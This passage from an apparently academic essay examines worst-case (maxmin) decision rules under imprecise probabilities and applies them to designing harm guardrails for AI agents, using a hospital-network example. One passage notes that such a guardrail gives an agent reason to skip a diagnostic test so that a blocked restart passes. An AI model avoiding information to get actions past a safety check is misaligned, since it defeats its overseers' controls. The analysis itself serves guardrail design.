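Mahtani (2016) works out the figures for the maxmin rule in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. Bet A's lowest expected value is −$5, when H has a probability of 0.8, and bet B's is −$7.50, when H has a probability of 0.1. Rejecting a bet is worth $0, so the rule rejects each bet when it is considered alone.

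A guardrail that checks actions one at a time could make the same mistake. Suppose one change to the hospital's network would add 10 hours of downtime a year if the hardware is worn out and save 15 hours if it is not. A second change would save 15 hours if the hardware is worn out and add 10 if it is not. If the probability that the hardware is worn out could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, a worst-case check blocks both changes, even though making both would save five hours a year in either case. A check that used any single probability would allow at least one of them.

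This advantage of a single probability depends on the effects of the two changes adding up. Suppose each change alone would cause an outage in one of two equally likely cases, but the two together are harmless. A guardrail that averages over the cases would put the risk of each change at 50 percent and also block both. Any guardrail can go wrong if it separately judges actions that interact, but a worst-case rule can go wrong even when the effects add, as Elga's bets show.

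The obvious reply is to judge the package. If you could choose among both bets, either one and neither, the maxmin rule would take both, because $5 is the highest of the four lowest values. The bets come one at a time, but someone who knows that they will follow the rule can look ahead:

| Decision about bet A | Lowest value if you then accept B | Lowest value if you then reject B |
|---|---|---|
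| Accept | $5 | −$5 |
| Reject | −$7.50 | $0 |

You would accept B if you had accepted A, but not otherwise. You are therefore choosing between a sure $5 and nothing when you decide about A, so under the maxmin rule you accept A. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against Elga's argument in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the argument does not refute the rule. Elga added that the rule has other drawbacks, such as sometimes having you pay to avoid relevant information.

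Elga also objects to rules that make the decision about B depend on what happened with A, because B changes your winnings by the same amount either way and you care only about money. But the maxmin rule rejects B whether you turned down A or never saw it. It accepts B only if you already hold A, in which case B turns a gamble into a sure $5. Mahtani thinks that a person who follows the rule has good reason to care whether they already hold A. Insisting that B must be worth the same whatever else you hold amounts to insisting that the values of bets always add up. That is true only for people with a single distribution, so the objection would assume what Elga set out to prove.

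Mahtani objects to looking ahead for a different reason, arguing that people with imprecise beliefs can't predict their own choices. If someone briefly shows you a large jar of sweets and asks whether it holds at least 150, you might answer yes or no on a whim. Mahtani thinks your bets on H would be just as unstable at any odds within your range, so when you decide about A, you don't know what you will do about B.

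This is a weaker objection to a guardrail, because its designers can work out what a fixed program will approve, though they cannot be sure what the agent will do. If the guardrail allows the first change because the second would make it safe, and the agent never makes the second, the hospital is left exposed to the risk from the first. A guardrail should approve changes as a package only if the agent has to carry out all of them. It also needs a record of what it has already approved, since earlier actions can change the risk of later ones.

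Judging packages can also make a guardrail stricter, since actions that each stay below C may together exceed it.

Other philosophers have designed rules under which a person accepts at least one of Elga's bets without considering worst cases. In Sarah Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), a person with a set of distributions identifies with one of them, acts on it, and seldom switches. Bradley's *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2019) tests this rule and two similar ones on Ellsberg's three-color urn, with a separate draw for each pair of bets. All three rules fail to justify the usual choices, because no single distribution favors both. The maxmin rule with foresight justifies these choices and also leads a person to accept at least one of Elga's bets.

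Bradley still objects that the maxmin rule ranks every pair of options, although one reason for having imprecise beliefs was to let people suspend judgment. Elga makes a similar point about a rule that uses the midpoint of the range. Under that rule, you would pay at most $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, which seems odd if the evidence is too vague to settle on a probability of 45 percent. The maxmin rule also gives an exact price, $10. I don't think this matters much for a guardrail, which has to allow or block each action however vague the evidence is.

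*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. It argues that a rule is defective if it requires you to give up a sure gain, but not if it merely permits you to. This defends permissive rules such as Levi's requirement, under which you may accept or reject each bet, but not the maxmin rule applied to one bet at a time, which requires you to reject both. And if a guardrail's rule permits either verdict, the designer needs another rule to choose between them.

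Another reply separates belief from choice. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence". If Joyce is right, trouble with bets does not show that beliefs should be precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who cannot compare two goods also run into trouble over a series of choices, and that this does not prove that all goods are comparable. This reply defends representing beliefs with a set of distributions, but it gives no reason to choose by the worst one.

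### A belief that changes with the options

We can ask which single probability would explain a choice that someone makes by the maxmin rule. Such a probability always exists if the options include every way of randomizing among them. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for games in 1928. If $F$ is a set of options of this kind and $\mathcal P$ is a closed, convex set of distributions, then

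$$\max_{f\in F}\min_{P\in\mathcal P} E_P[u(f)] \;=\; \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\max_{f\in F} E_P[u(f)]$$

Let $f^*$ be the maxmin choice and $P^*$ a distribution that gives the minimum on the right. Statisticians call $P^*$ a least favorable prior. Under $P^*$, no option has an expected utility above the right-hand value, and the expected utility of $f^*$ is at least the left-hand value. The two values are equal, so $f^*$ is a best option under $P^*$.

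The theorem depends on including randomized options. In Halpern's urn, with 30 red marbles and 70 that are blue or yellow, the maxmin rule selects red, even though red is not the best bet under any distribution. If you can also toss a fair coin to choose between blue and yellow, the rule selects the coin toss, which wins 35 percent of the time whatever the mixture. The coin toss is a best option if there are 35 blue and 35 yellow marbles.

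For Elga's bets, the probability that explains the choice depends on what is on offer:

| Options | Maxmin choice | Probabilities of H that explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A or nothing | Nothing | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Bet B or nothing | Nothing | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Both bets, either one or neither | Both bets | 0.4 to 0.6 |

A critic can argue that people's choices should express their beliefs, and that their beliefs about H should not depend on which bets they are offered. By this standard, a person who follows the maxmin rule has no stable belief about H.

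Likewise, a single distribution could explain both of the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-color problem only as ties. Bradley points out that ties can't be the whole explanation, because someone who dislikes ambiguity would still choose I if the prize for II rose very slightly. Anyone who thinks the Ellsberg choices are reasonable therefore has to accept that no single distribution explains all of a reasonable person's choices.

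The best answer to the charge is that the belief is the whole set of priors, not the least favorable one, and that set stays at 10 to 80 percent in every row of the table. The maxmin rule also keeps a guardrail's ranking of two actions the same when an agent proposes a third, because each action's lowest expected utility depends only on that action. Under minimax regret, proposing a third action can change how the guardrail ranks the first two.

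Nobody should read the probability behind a worst-case verdict as an estimate. A guardrail may block one change because the hardware could be worn out and another because the same hardware could be sound. Both harm bounds can be correct as upper limits, even if no single model gives both figures. But an engineer who took the first verdict as a forecast might replace the hardware because of an 80 percent probability of wear, when 80 percent was only the top of the range.

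### When only the worst model counts

The maxmin rule can also ignore most of what the models predict. Suppose the agent proposes three versions of a change to the hospital's network, all with the same benefit, and models 1 to 3 are plausible:

| Version | Harm under model 1 | Harm under model 2 | Harm under model 3 | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Y | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
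| Z | 1.79% | 1.79% | 1.79% | 1.79% |

X is much safer than Y under the first two models, which together have 90 percent of the posterior weight, and equally safe under the third. The maxmin rule nevertheless ranks X and Y equally, though it seems that one should prefer an action that is better under some plausible model and worse under none. The monotonicity axiom allows this tie because it requires only that X be ranked at least as high as Y.

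Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, describes a weaker requirement called maximality, which rules out an option only if some alternative is better under every distribution in the set. Maxmin choices always meet this requirement. But Y meets it too, because the set includes a distribution that assigns probability 1 to model 3, under which X and Y are equally good.

A simple fix is to break ties with the posterior average. Averaging over the three models with rescaled weights gives a 0.22 percent probability of harm for X and 1.74 percent for Y, so the tie-break selects X. But exact ties are rare, and this fix doesn't help with Z. The maxmin rule prefers Z to X because Z's harm bound is a hundredth of a percentage point lower, even though Z is almost 18 times as likely as X to cause harm under models 1 and 2.

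A better repair gives the average a small weight $\varepsilon$ in every comparison:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{harm bound} + \varepsilon\times\text{posterior average}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the figure is 1.64 percent for X and 1.79 percent for Y and Z. X beats Z whenever $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.006. This is still the maxmin rule, applied to a smaller set in which every distribution gives each model some weight, so it satisfies all six axioms. Gajdos and colleagues shrink a set the same way, but toward its geometric center rather than the posterior.

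A designer should use the adjusted figure only to rank actions, because it can be lower than the true probability of harm. The guardrail should still compare the unadjusted bound with C to decide whether to allow an action. X, Y and Z all pass when C is 2 percent, and a guardrail that only allows or blocks actions does not need to rank them. Savochkin's rule similarly uses the worst case to discard options and a leading prior to choose among the rest.

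### Accuracy

Another criticism concerns the beliefs themselves. Forecasters want their forecasts to be close to the truth, and a scoring rule measures how close they are. The Brier score, for example, gives a forecast $r$ for H a penalty of $(1-r)^2$ if H is true and $r^2$ if it is false. Someone whose probability for H is $p$ expects a penalty of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$$

which is lowest when $r = p$ and higher for every other forecast. A score with this property is strictly proper. It rewards people for reporting exactly what they believe.

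In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous, single-number score can be strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. To see the difficulty, suppose you extend the Brier score to cover a forecast of 10 to 80 percent, and give that forecast the same penalty whether H is true or false. A forecast of exactly 50 percent gets a penalty of 0.25 either way.

- If the range has a penalty above 0.25, the forecast of 50 percent does better whatever happens, so nobody has a reason to report the range.
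- If its penalty is below 0.25, people who believe that the probability is exactly 50 percent would do better to report the range, and the score no longer rewards their honesty.
- If its penalty is exactly 0.25, reporting the range is no better than reporting 50 percent.

Even if the penalty depends on whether H is true, either some exact forecast does at least as well as the range in both cases, or the range does better than some exact forecast in both cases.

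In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that Joyce must give up either his view that accuracy makes beliefs rational or his view that beliefs should sometimes be imprecise. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) lists a 2017 paper by Miriam Schoenfield among several similar impossibility results and suggests a way around them. Under this approach, the person who will use the forecast first tells the forecaster how they will choose when the distributions disagree, for instance by using the worst case. The forecaster can't settle this alone without giving up the imprecision.

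These results count against using a set of probabilities as a forecast, but a harm bound only has to be rarely below the true probability of harm, not close to it. If the true probability is 1 percent, 5 percent is a poor forecast but a correct bound. A designer who wants both can report the posterior average as the forecast and use the bound to decide what to block.

Developers commonly train predictors with strictly proper scores, which reward a single probability. The theorem means they cannot expect a predictor to learn to report honest ranges from the same kind of score. They have to construct the set in some other way, for example by keeping several models and comparing them.

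### Sets too wide to learn from

If a set is wide enough, evidence may never narrow it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Suppose either model 1 or model 4 is true, and you give model 4 a probability of $x$. If the data have a probability of $p_1$ under model 1 and $p_4$ under model 4, Bayes' rule changes $x$ to

$$\frac{p_4\,x}{p_4\,x + p_1(1-x)}$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so does this fraction, as long as the data had some chance under both models. A set that includes every value of $x$ therefore includes every value after updating too. For example, suppose the data are 100 times as likely under model 1 as under model 4. A prior of 99 percent for model 4 drops to about 50 percent, but a prior of 99.99 percent drops only to about 99 percent, and even higher priors end up closer to 100 percent. Someone who applies the maxmin rule to this set would be as worried about model 4 after decades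 of reassuring data as on the first day.

Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, traces the problem to a common reason for using sets, which is that beliefs should go no further than the evidence. The set then has to include every distribution compatible with the evidence. At the beginning, when there is hardly any evidence, that is almost every distribution, so inertia affects almost all beliefs. Vallinder thinks the way out is to admit that the initial set is largely a subjective choice. But people who admit this lose much of their advantage over a Bayesian who subjectively chooses a single prior.

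Walley was less worried. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls completely uninformative sets "rather trivial models" and notes that slightly narrower sets allow learning. If the probability of model 4 starts anywhere between 1 and 99 percent, data that favor model 1 by 100 to 1 reduce the highest probability of model 4 to about 50 percent, and a second, equally strong batch reduces it to 1 percent. One can also drop priors that predicted the data badly, as Kovach's likelihood test does.

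More recent work suggests that inertia is avoidable. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it does not arise for a large class of imprecise beliefs. *Evidentialism inertia and imprecise probability* (2024) finds that Kyburg's system avoids it in very broad circumstances. But Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, points out that where inertia occurs, a person's beliefs may depend on whether they thought of a new possibility before or after getting the evidence.

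The 2024 guardrail avoids inertia because it starts from one prior, which gives each model a definite posterior weight. A model that keeps predicting badly eventually falls below the plausibility cutoff κ, and the guardrail removes it. Without such removals, the harm bound could stay high forever, because it takes the highest value over every possible weighting of the plausible models. In the hospital example, model 4 has a posterior weight of 0.03 and passes the cutoff of 0.02. If the next month's data are ten times as likely under each of the other models, its weight falls to about 0.003. The guardrail then drops model 4, and the harm bound falls from 40 percent to 5 percent.

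Data can also lower the worst-case probability of harm over a set of priors if none of the priors is extreme. When the hospital let each model's weight range from half to twice its original value, the highest average probability of harm was 4.9 percent. After the same month of data it fell to 1.7 percent, so the hospital's change passes with C at 2 percent.

With a lower κ, the guardrail learns more slowly. At κ = 0.00005, the data would have to be more than 600 times as likely under the other models before the guardrail dropped model 4.

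## Plans that are approved and then rejected

An AI agent usually carries out a task in several steps and learns things along the way, so a guardrail may have to check the same step twice, once as part of a plan and again just before the agent takes it. A worst-case rule can approve the plan and then reject the step, even if the agent has only learned something that the plan already allowed for.

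Suppose the hospital's network keeps dropping connections because exactly one part is faulty. Maintenance records give a one-third chance that it is the power unit. Otherwise it is the router or a cable, but nobody knows how to divide the remaining two thirds between them. These are the odds in Ellsberg's three-color urn, this time with black as the color whose share is known. The agent plans to test the cables and then make one of two repairs. Restarting the system does harm if the power unit is faulty, and updating the router's software does harm if the router is. Both repairs are harmless if a cable is faulty.

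| Repair | Does harm if the fault is in | Harm bound before the test | Harm bound once the test rules out the cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | The power unit (black) | 1/3 | 1 |
| Update | The router (red) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last column comes from prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set. If the router had a probability of $r$ before the test, then ruling out the cables gives the power unit a probability of

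$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + r}$$

This is 1/3 when $r$ is 2/3, and 1 when $r$ is 0. The router's probability is 1 minus this, so it lies between 0 and 2/3.

Before the test, restarting has a lower harm bound than updating, so someone who goes by the worst case plans to restart if the cables are fine. If the cables turn out to be fine, updating then has the lower bound, and the same person drops the plan.

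To bring the figures closer to a realistic cutoff, suppose the wrong repair causes an outage only 2.7 percent of the time. The harm bound for restarting is 0.9 percent before the test and 2.7 percent after it, while the bound for updating stays at 1.8 percent. With the cutoff C at 2 percent, the guardrail approves a plan that ends in a restart. After the test, it blocks the restart and allows the update, even though the update's bound was twice the restart's before the test.

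A fixed cutoff can cause some reversals without any ambiguity. If the hospital knew that all three faults were equally likely, the risk of restarting would be 0.9 percent before the test and 1.35 percent after it, because the harmless cable fault would no longer bring the average down. A guardrail with C at 1 percent would approve the plan and then block the step here too. But with a single distribution, ruling out the cables multiplies the risks of both repairs by the same factor, so the safer repair always remains safer.

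### Two conditions that imply the sure-thing principle

Dynamic consistency means that a plan judged best in advance is still judged best when its later steps come due. In the theory of dynamic choice, consequentialism means that a later decision depends only on what can still happen, not on past choices or events now ruled out. (The word has a different meaning in ethics.) Both conditions are attractive, and planning methods that work backward from the last decision to the first rely on them.

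Together they imply the sure-thing principle. Suppose you prefer act $f$ to act $g$, and the two give the same outcome unless event $E$ happens. Let $f'$ and $g'$ be the same acts with that shared outcome replaced by a different one. Under the principle, you must also prefer $f'$ to $g'$.

1. By dynamic consistency, you still prefer $f$ to $g$ when you learn that $E$ has happened.
2. Once $E$ has happened, $f'$ offers exactly what $f$ does, and $g'$ exactly what $g$ does. By consequentialism, you prefer $f'$ to $g'$.
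3. By dynamic consistency again, you must also have preferred $f'$ in advance. Otherwise you would have planned on $g'$ and then changed your mind.

So changing the shared outcome cannot change your preference. In the garden party example, $E$ is a dry day and the shared outcome is what happens to the deposit if it rains.

Anyone who makes the usual Ellsberg choices violates the sure-thing principle, and must therefore give up at least part of either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, describes a choice among these two properties and a third, the freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity. A theory can have any two in full, or all three in part.

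The argument also assumes what decision theorists call reduction: people value a plan exactly as they would value a single act that has the same outcome as the plan in every state. The philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, would rather give up reduction than condemn ambiguity aversion. In their version of the three-color urn, ruling out one color turns a bet with a known chance of winning into a bet with an unknown one. Similarly, the cable test changes the chance that restarting causes harm from exactly one third to anywhere between one third and one. Someone who cares about knowing the chances therefore has a reason to prefer a different repair after the test. If they foresee this, they will not plan to restart, so they never break a plan.

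This answers the charge of inconsistency, because a plan may reasonably have a different value if news arrives partway through. But the hospital still ends up with the update, even though before the test the harm bound for restarting was half that for the update.

### News that makes every forecast vaguer

The cable test can widen the range of probabilities for a power fault, but only if it rules out the cables. If it finds a bad cable, the probability of a power fault drops to exactly zero. The test is therefore a one-sided version of dilation, which Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) studied in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. In dilation, the range of probabilities widens whatever the result.

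*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) repeats a standard example with two coin tosses. You know that each toss is fair but have no idea how the two are connected, so they might always match, always differ or do anything in between. Your probability for heads on the second toss is exactly 1/2 at first, but after you see the first toss it becomes a range from 0 to 1, whichever way that toss landed.

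The same thing can happen with harm. Suppose an action has a known 1.5 percent chance of causing harm, and a light on the server is red half of the time and green the other half. Nobody knows how the light relates to the harm. All the harm might happen when the light is red, or all of it when it is green, so after you see either color, the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 3 percent. With C at 2 percent, a guardrail that checks before looking at the light approves the action, and one that checks afterward blocks it whichever color the light is.

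A single distribution cannot produce this result. The probability of harm before you look is a weighted average of the probabilities after red and after green, so at least one color must leave it no higher. The range also would not widen if the hospital knew that the light was unrelated to the harm, because the figure would stay at 1.5 percent.

The 2024 guardrail is subject to dilation even though it has a single prior. Suppose it gives equal weight to two theories, each with a 1.5 percent overall chance of harm. Under the first, harm happens only when a light is red, and under the second, only when it is green. Both theories assign the colors equal probability, so seeing the light does not change their weights. After a red light, the first theory gives a 3 percent chance of harm and the second gives zero. The harm bound therefore rises from 1.5 to 3 percent, while the posterior average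 stays at 1.5 percent.

The guarantee that Bengio and colleagues proved still holds. The true probability of harm was 1.5 percent before anyone looked, and after a red light it is either 3 percent or zero, so the harm bound is at least as high as the true probability both times. The reversal comes from basing decisions on the bound.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result. The result, which they credit to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, is that free information is worth having before a decision. With the usual stakes, where success is worth 1 and harm −49, allowing the action without looking at the light has an expected utility of 0.25. After looking, the lowest expected utility is −0.5, so the maxmin rule blocks the action and the hospital gets 0. Someone who follows the rule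 and foresees this would give up as much as a quarter of the value of a success to keep the light covered.

### The naive planner

Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider behavior like this a reason to reject ambiguity aversion as a form of rational choice. Their critique, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, appeared in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2009 with comments from other researchers. In it, they say that anyone who accepts the Ellsberg choices must also accept behavior that most economists would find absurd. Their examples use the three-color urn, where again you know only that a third of the balls are black. Prizes are $10, and you value money linearly.

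The simplest way to handle a future change of mind is not to notice it. Economists call such a person naive. Suppose you can have a bet on black or yellow for free. For ten cents, you can have a more flexible bet instead, which also wins on yellow but lets you choose between black and red after you hear that the ball is not yellow. The flexible bet has these lowest expected values, after the fee:

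| When you evaluate it | If you choose black | If you choose red |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | $3.23 | $6.57 |
| After hearing "not yellow" | $3.23 | −$0.10 |

The free bet is worth $3.33, so you pay the ten cents and plan to choose red. If the ball is not yellow, you choose black. You have then paid ten cents for a bet on black or yellow that you could have had for nothing, so you are worse off whatever the color of the ball.

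Siniscalchi agrees that a preference is irrational if it leads to such dominated choices. He regards naive planning as a failure to think ahead that a theory of ambiguity need not include.

A hospital could make the same mistake if the cable test takes the network down for an hour. It runs the test because it plans to restart if the cables are fine, but then the guardrail allows only the update. The hospital could have done the update without losing an hour to the test.

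In the simulation by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail checks only the next action at each step. A guardrail like this never approves a whole plan, so it never rejects a plan it has already approved. But the agent then has to predict which of its later steps will pass, or it may start work that it cannot finish. Stopping halfway through a repair to a hospital's network, for example, may itself be dangerous.

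### Refusing free information

A sophisticated planner predicts their own later choices and picks the best plan they will actually carry out. Such a planner takes the free bet on black or yellow. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein think sophistication leads to a different absurdity. Suppose you win on yellow in any case and must choose black or red as your other winning color. You can choose now or after learning whether the ball is yellow.

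- If you choose now, you take red. You win on red or yellow, which is worth $6.67.
- If you wait for the news, you know that you will take black. You win on black or yellow, which is worth $3.33.

You therefore refuse the news and would pay up to $3.33 to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that a statistician who chose to ignore some of the available data should be embarrassed. They find refusing information especially odd here, because the usual reason for taking ambiguity seriously is that people lack reliable information.

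Siniscalchi replies that the two options differ in more than information. If you choose now, you also commit yourself to red, and you are paying for that commitment. He compares this to someone who prefers an even chance of $10 to a sure $2. That choice doesn't show a love of risk, since the gamble also has a higher average payoff. To learn whether someone dislikes information itself, you would have to let them commit to any plan, with or without the news. They could then never do worse with the news, because they could plan to ignore it.

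In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, the news is useless even to someone who can commit, because every bet it makes possible is also available without it. Siniscalchi changes the example so that the news is useful to someone who can commit. One bet now wins on black or yellow, and the other wins only on red. Without the news, the better bet is black or yellow, which is worth $3.33. With the news and the power to commit, you could plan to bet on black or yellow if the ball is yellow and on red otherwise. You would then win on red or yellow, which is worth $6.67. If you can't commit, you will choose black or yellow whatever you hear, so you still get $3.33 and the news loses all its value. Siniscalchi reports that in a richer example it loses only part of its value.

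Al-Najjar and Weinstein had rejected commitment as an excuse. A player in a game may commit in order to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away cigarettes because reasoning won't remove the craving. But an ambiguity-averse person's future choice, they argue, comes from their own way of thinking about the urn, which they are free to change. Siniscalchi agrees that the reason for committing in a game does not apply to someone choosing alone, but sees no useful distinction between the smoker's craving and the later preference for black. If someone has thought their preferences over and still has them, objecting to the resulting need for commitment is only objecting to their dynamic inconsistency.

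Siniscalchi seems right about the cause. But a defense based on preferences people have thought over does not apply to a guardrail, which has no preferences until someone designs it. Its designer is free to change the rule, which is the position Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe, and needs a reason to keep one that makes test results unwelcome.

In the network example, the guardrail lets the agent restart the system if it skips the cable test but blocks the restart if the test shows that the cables are fine, so an agent that wants to restart can gain by not testing. Any guardrail with a cutoff gives an agent some reason to avoid bad news. With dilation, as with the light on the server, the agent has a reason to avoid the news whatever the result. A guardrail that uses the posterior average never creates an incentive to avoid every result, because at least one possible result would leave the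 risk no higher.

### A sunk cost that changes a later choice

Someone who wants to keep to their plans can instead give up consequentialism. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example against this approach involves a sunk cost. Before the draw, you may invest $S$ dollars, which gets you $10 if the ball is yellow. If it is not yellow, you choose between a $10 bet on black and a $10 bet on red, whether or not you invested. The four plans have these lowest expected values:

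| | Bet on black if not yellow | Bet on red if not yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Don't invest | 10/3 | 0 |
| Invest | 10/3 − S | 20/3 − S |

Investing is worthwhile if $S$ is below $10/3 (about $3.33). When $S$ is $3, the best plan is to invest and bet on red, which is worth about $3.67. When $S$ is $3.50, the best plan is to keep the money and bet on black. Suppose the ball is not yellow. The investment has paid nothing, and the investor cannot recover the money. The person who invested now bets on red and the person who did not bets on black, although both have the same information and the same two bets available. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as the familiar mistake of letting a sunk cost affect a decision.

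Siniscalchi thinks the mention of sunk costs mainly serves to provoke economists. The cost affects the later choice only by determining whether you invest. If you set $S$ to zero and compared what the same person would do after investing and after not investing, you would find the same difference. The choice depends on whether yellow would have paid, even after yellow is ruled out. Rejecting consequentialism means allowing this dependence, so people who have rejected it on purpose will not be surprised.

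Still, Siniscalchi shares some of the discomfort. Someone who uses the maxmin rule can stick to the plan after investing only by dropping the distributions that favor black. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's calculation, the probability of red after the news then ranges from 1/3 to 2/3 for someone who invested, and from 0 to 2/3 for someone who did not.

In a starker example from Siniscalchi, a third of the balls in an urn are black and at most a third are red. If the ball drawn is not yellow, you can bet on black or on red, and a correct bet wins $1.

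- If yellow would have paid nothing, the best plan is to bet on black. You can keep every distribution, and the odds remain ambiguous.
- If yellow would have paid $1, a plan to bet on red is as good as any other. To stick to it, you have to discard every distribution except the one that makes all three colors equally likely, and the ambiguity disappears.

The news is the same in both cases, so how ambiguous the odds are depends on a prize you can no longer win. Siniscalchi finds this hard to reconcile with the usual idea, from Ellsberg, that ambiguity depends on the quality of a person's information.

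Without consequentialism, a guardrail could give different verdicts on a restart to two hospitals with the same faulty network and the same test results. The verdicts would depend on what each hospital had planned to do about a bad cable, even though neither has one. An engineer asked to explain the different verdicts could not point to any present difference in risk.

### Whether a set of distributions is a belief

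Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to calling a set of distributions a belief. In Savage's theory, you can work out a complete plan in advance and follow it, or wait for the news, apply Bayes' rule and then decide. Both methods lead to the same choices. Waiting is often much easier, because you only have to decide what to do in the case that arises.

With a set of distributions, following a plan made in advance and waiting to decide can lead to different choices. If you follow the plan, your set has to change in response to things other than facts, such as prizes you can no longer win. If you wait and update each distribution by Bayes' rule, you can predict that you will reject your own plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that these sets have little to do with what economists and game theorists mean by beliefs.

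Siniscalchi starts from preferences instead. In his view, the set is a convenient mathematical way to represent a person's preferences, and a theory is coherent if it can explain every preference by the conditions it keeps and the ones it relaxes. He thinks Al-Najjar and Weinstein are expressing a taste for one kind of model. Klaus Nehring, another commentator, takes a position between theirs in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009). He agrees that existing theories fail to explain the Ellsberg choices as rational responses to ambiguity. But he argues that rational people facing ambiguity should look for robust choices, that what counts as robust depends on the context, and that such choices may legitimately violate the standard consistency conditions.

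Another objection is to the common defense of ambiguity aversion as caution about having the wrong probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that if probabilities are only degrees of belief, there are no true ones to get wrong. They prefer the mathematician Émile Borel's view that the true probability is the one the best-informed people would share. On this view, caution makes sense when someone else is better informed and may act against you, a case they think game theory handles better.

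This objection has less force against the harm bound. Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the theories generates the data, so there is a true probability of harm, which the guardrail could underestimate. Prior-by-prior updating also suits an upper bound, because if the true distribution is in the set before the news, its updated version is in the set afterward. The set can therefore bound the truth whether or not it qualifies as a belief. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples count against using the set to choose between plans.

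In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics and game theory. They grant that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. A designer who avoids these reversals by using a single prior still has to find a good one.

### Which condition people give up

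In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) examined which condition people violate. In Rotterdam, 157 participants made bets worth €10. One bag held 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The even-numbered cards had the same mixture.

Participants chose one color to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Someone who bet on blue for odd and yellow for even would win on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, because any shortage of blue meant more yellow. Betting on red both times would win on 66. The participants then learned whether the card was odd or even, and chose a color again. The hedge no longer worked, because red had 33 winning cards out of 100, while blue and yellow each had an unknown number.

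A dynamically consistent person keeps the color they chose earlier for that case. A consequentialist chooses as they would in a single draw from a bag with the same mixture. Each participant had already made that single-draw choice with a separate bag. Based on other choices with that bag, 42 percent of participants were neutral toward ambiguity and about a third were averse to it.

| Group | Violated dynamic consistency | Violated consequentialism |
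|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-averse (51 people) | 47% | 26% |
| Ambiguity-neutral (66 people) | 21% | 21% |
| Everyone (157 people) | 34% | 27% |

The ambiguity-averse participants violated dynamic consistency nearly twice as often as consequentialism. Nineteen of them seem to have satisfied both conditions, which should be impossible. Eighteen of the nineteen had bet on red for both odd and even cards, which gave them one fewer winning card than the hedge. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse participants who hedged, 17 switched to red after hearing the news and four kept their color.

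The experiment is a limited guide to planning because participants did not know that they would get to choose again, so it could not show whether they would have foreseen their own change of mind. A poor choice also cost them only about five cents on average. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that theories meant to describe people should give up dynamic consistency. This doesn't settle what a guardrail ought to do, but it does suggest that cautious people who approve an agent's plan will often judge a step afresh when it comes due.

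### When every step passes but the plan is too dangerous

Small risks can also add up. Every step of a plan can pass the guardrail although the plan as a whole is far too dangerous, and this requires no ambiguity at all. If each of $n$ steps has an independent probability $p$ of causing harm, the probability that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 25 steps at 10 percent each, this is about 93 percent. At 2 percent each, it is still about 40 percent.

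The simulation by Bengio and colleagues shows that better knowledge does not solve this problem. The guardrail that used the true probability of harm faced no ambiguity, and it nearly eliminated explosions when C was small enough. But explosions were common when C was 10 percent and an episode could last up to 25 steps.

To keep the total risk of 25 independent steps below 2 percent, a designer would have to limit each step to about 0.08 percent. A more flexible method is to give the whole task a budget of 2 percent and subtract the harm bound of each step the guardrail approves. When the budget runs out, the guardrail blocks all further steps. This method requires every harm bound to be correct, but the steps don't have to be independent, because the probability of at least one harm is never greater than the sum of the separate probabilities.

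With several models, a budget can be stricter than necessary. Suppose one step has a 1 percent chance of harm under model 1 and none under model 2, and the reverse is true of the next step. The two harm bounds use up the entire 2 percent budget, but the whole plan has only a 1 percent chance of causing harm under either model. Checking the whole plan under one model at a time avoids this overcount. The designer then has to decide whether the plan's approval still stands when a test result raises the harm bound of a later step, as the cable test does for the restart.

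## Ways to make worst-case choice consistent over time

The hospital could keep to its plans if it changed its set of distributions, how it revises that set, or its description of what it might learn. Each change has a drawback, which the cable test shows. Restarting does harm if the power unit is faulty, which has a one-third chance according to maintenance records. Updating does harm if the router is faulty, which has a chance anywhere from zero to two thirds. The hospital plans to restart if the cables are fine, but once the test shows that they are, updating has the lower harm bound.

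### Enlarging the set

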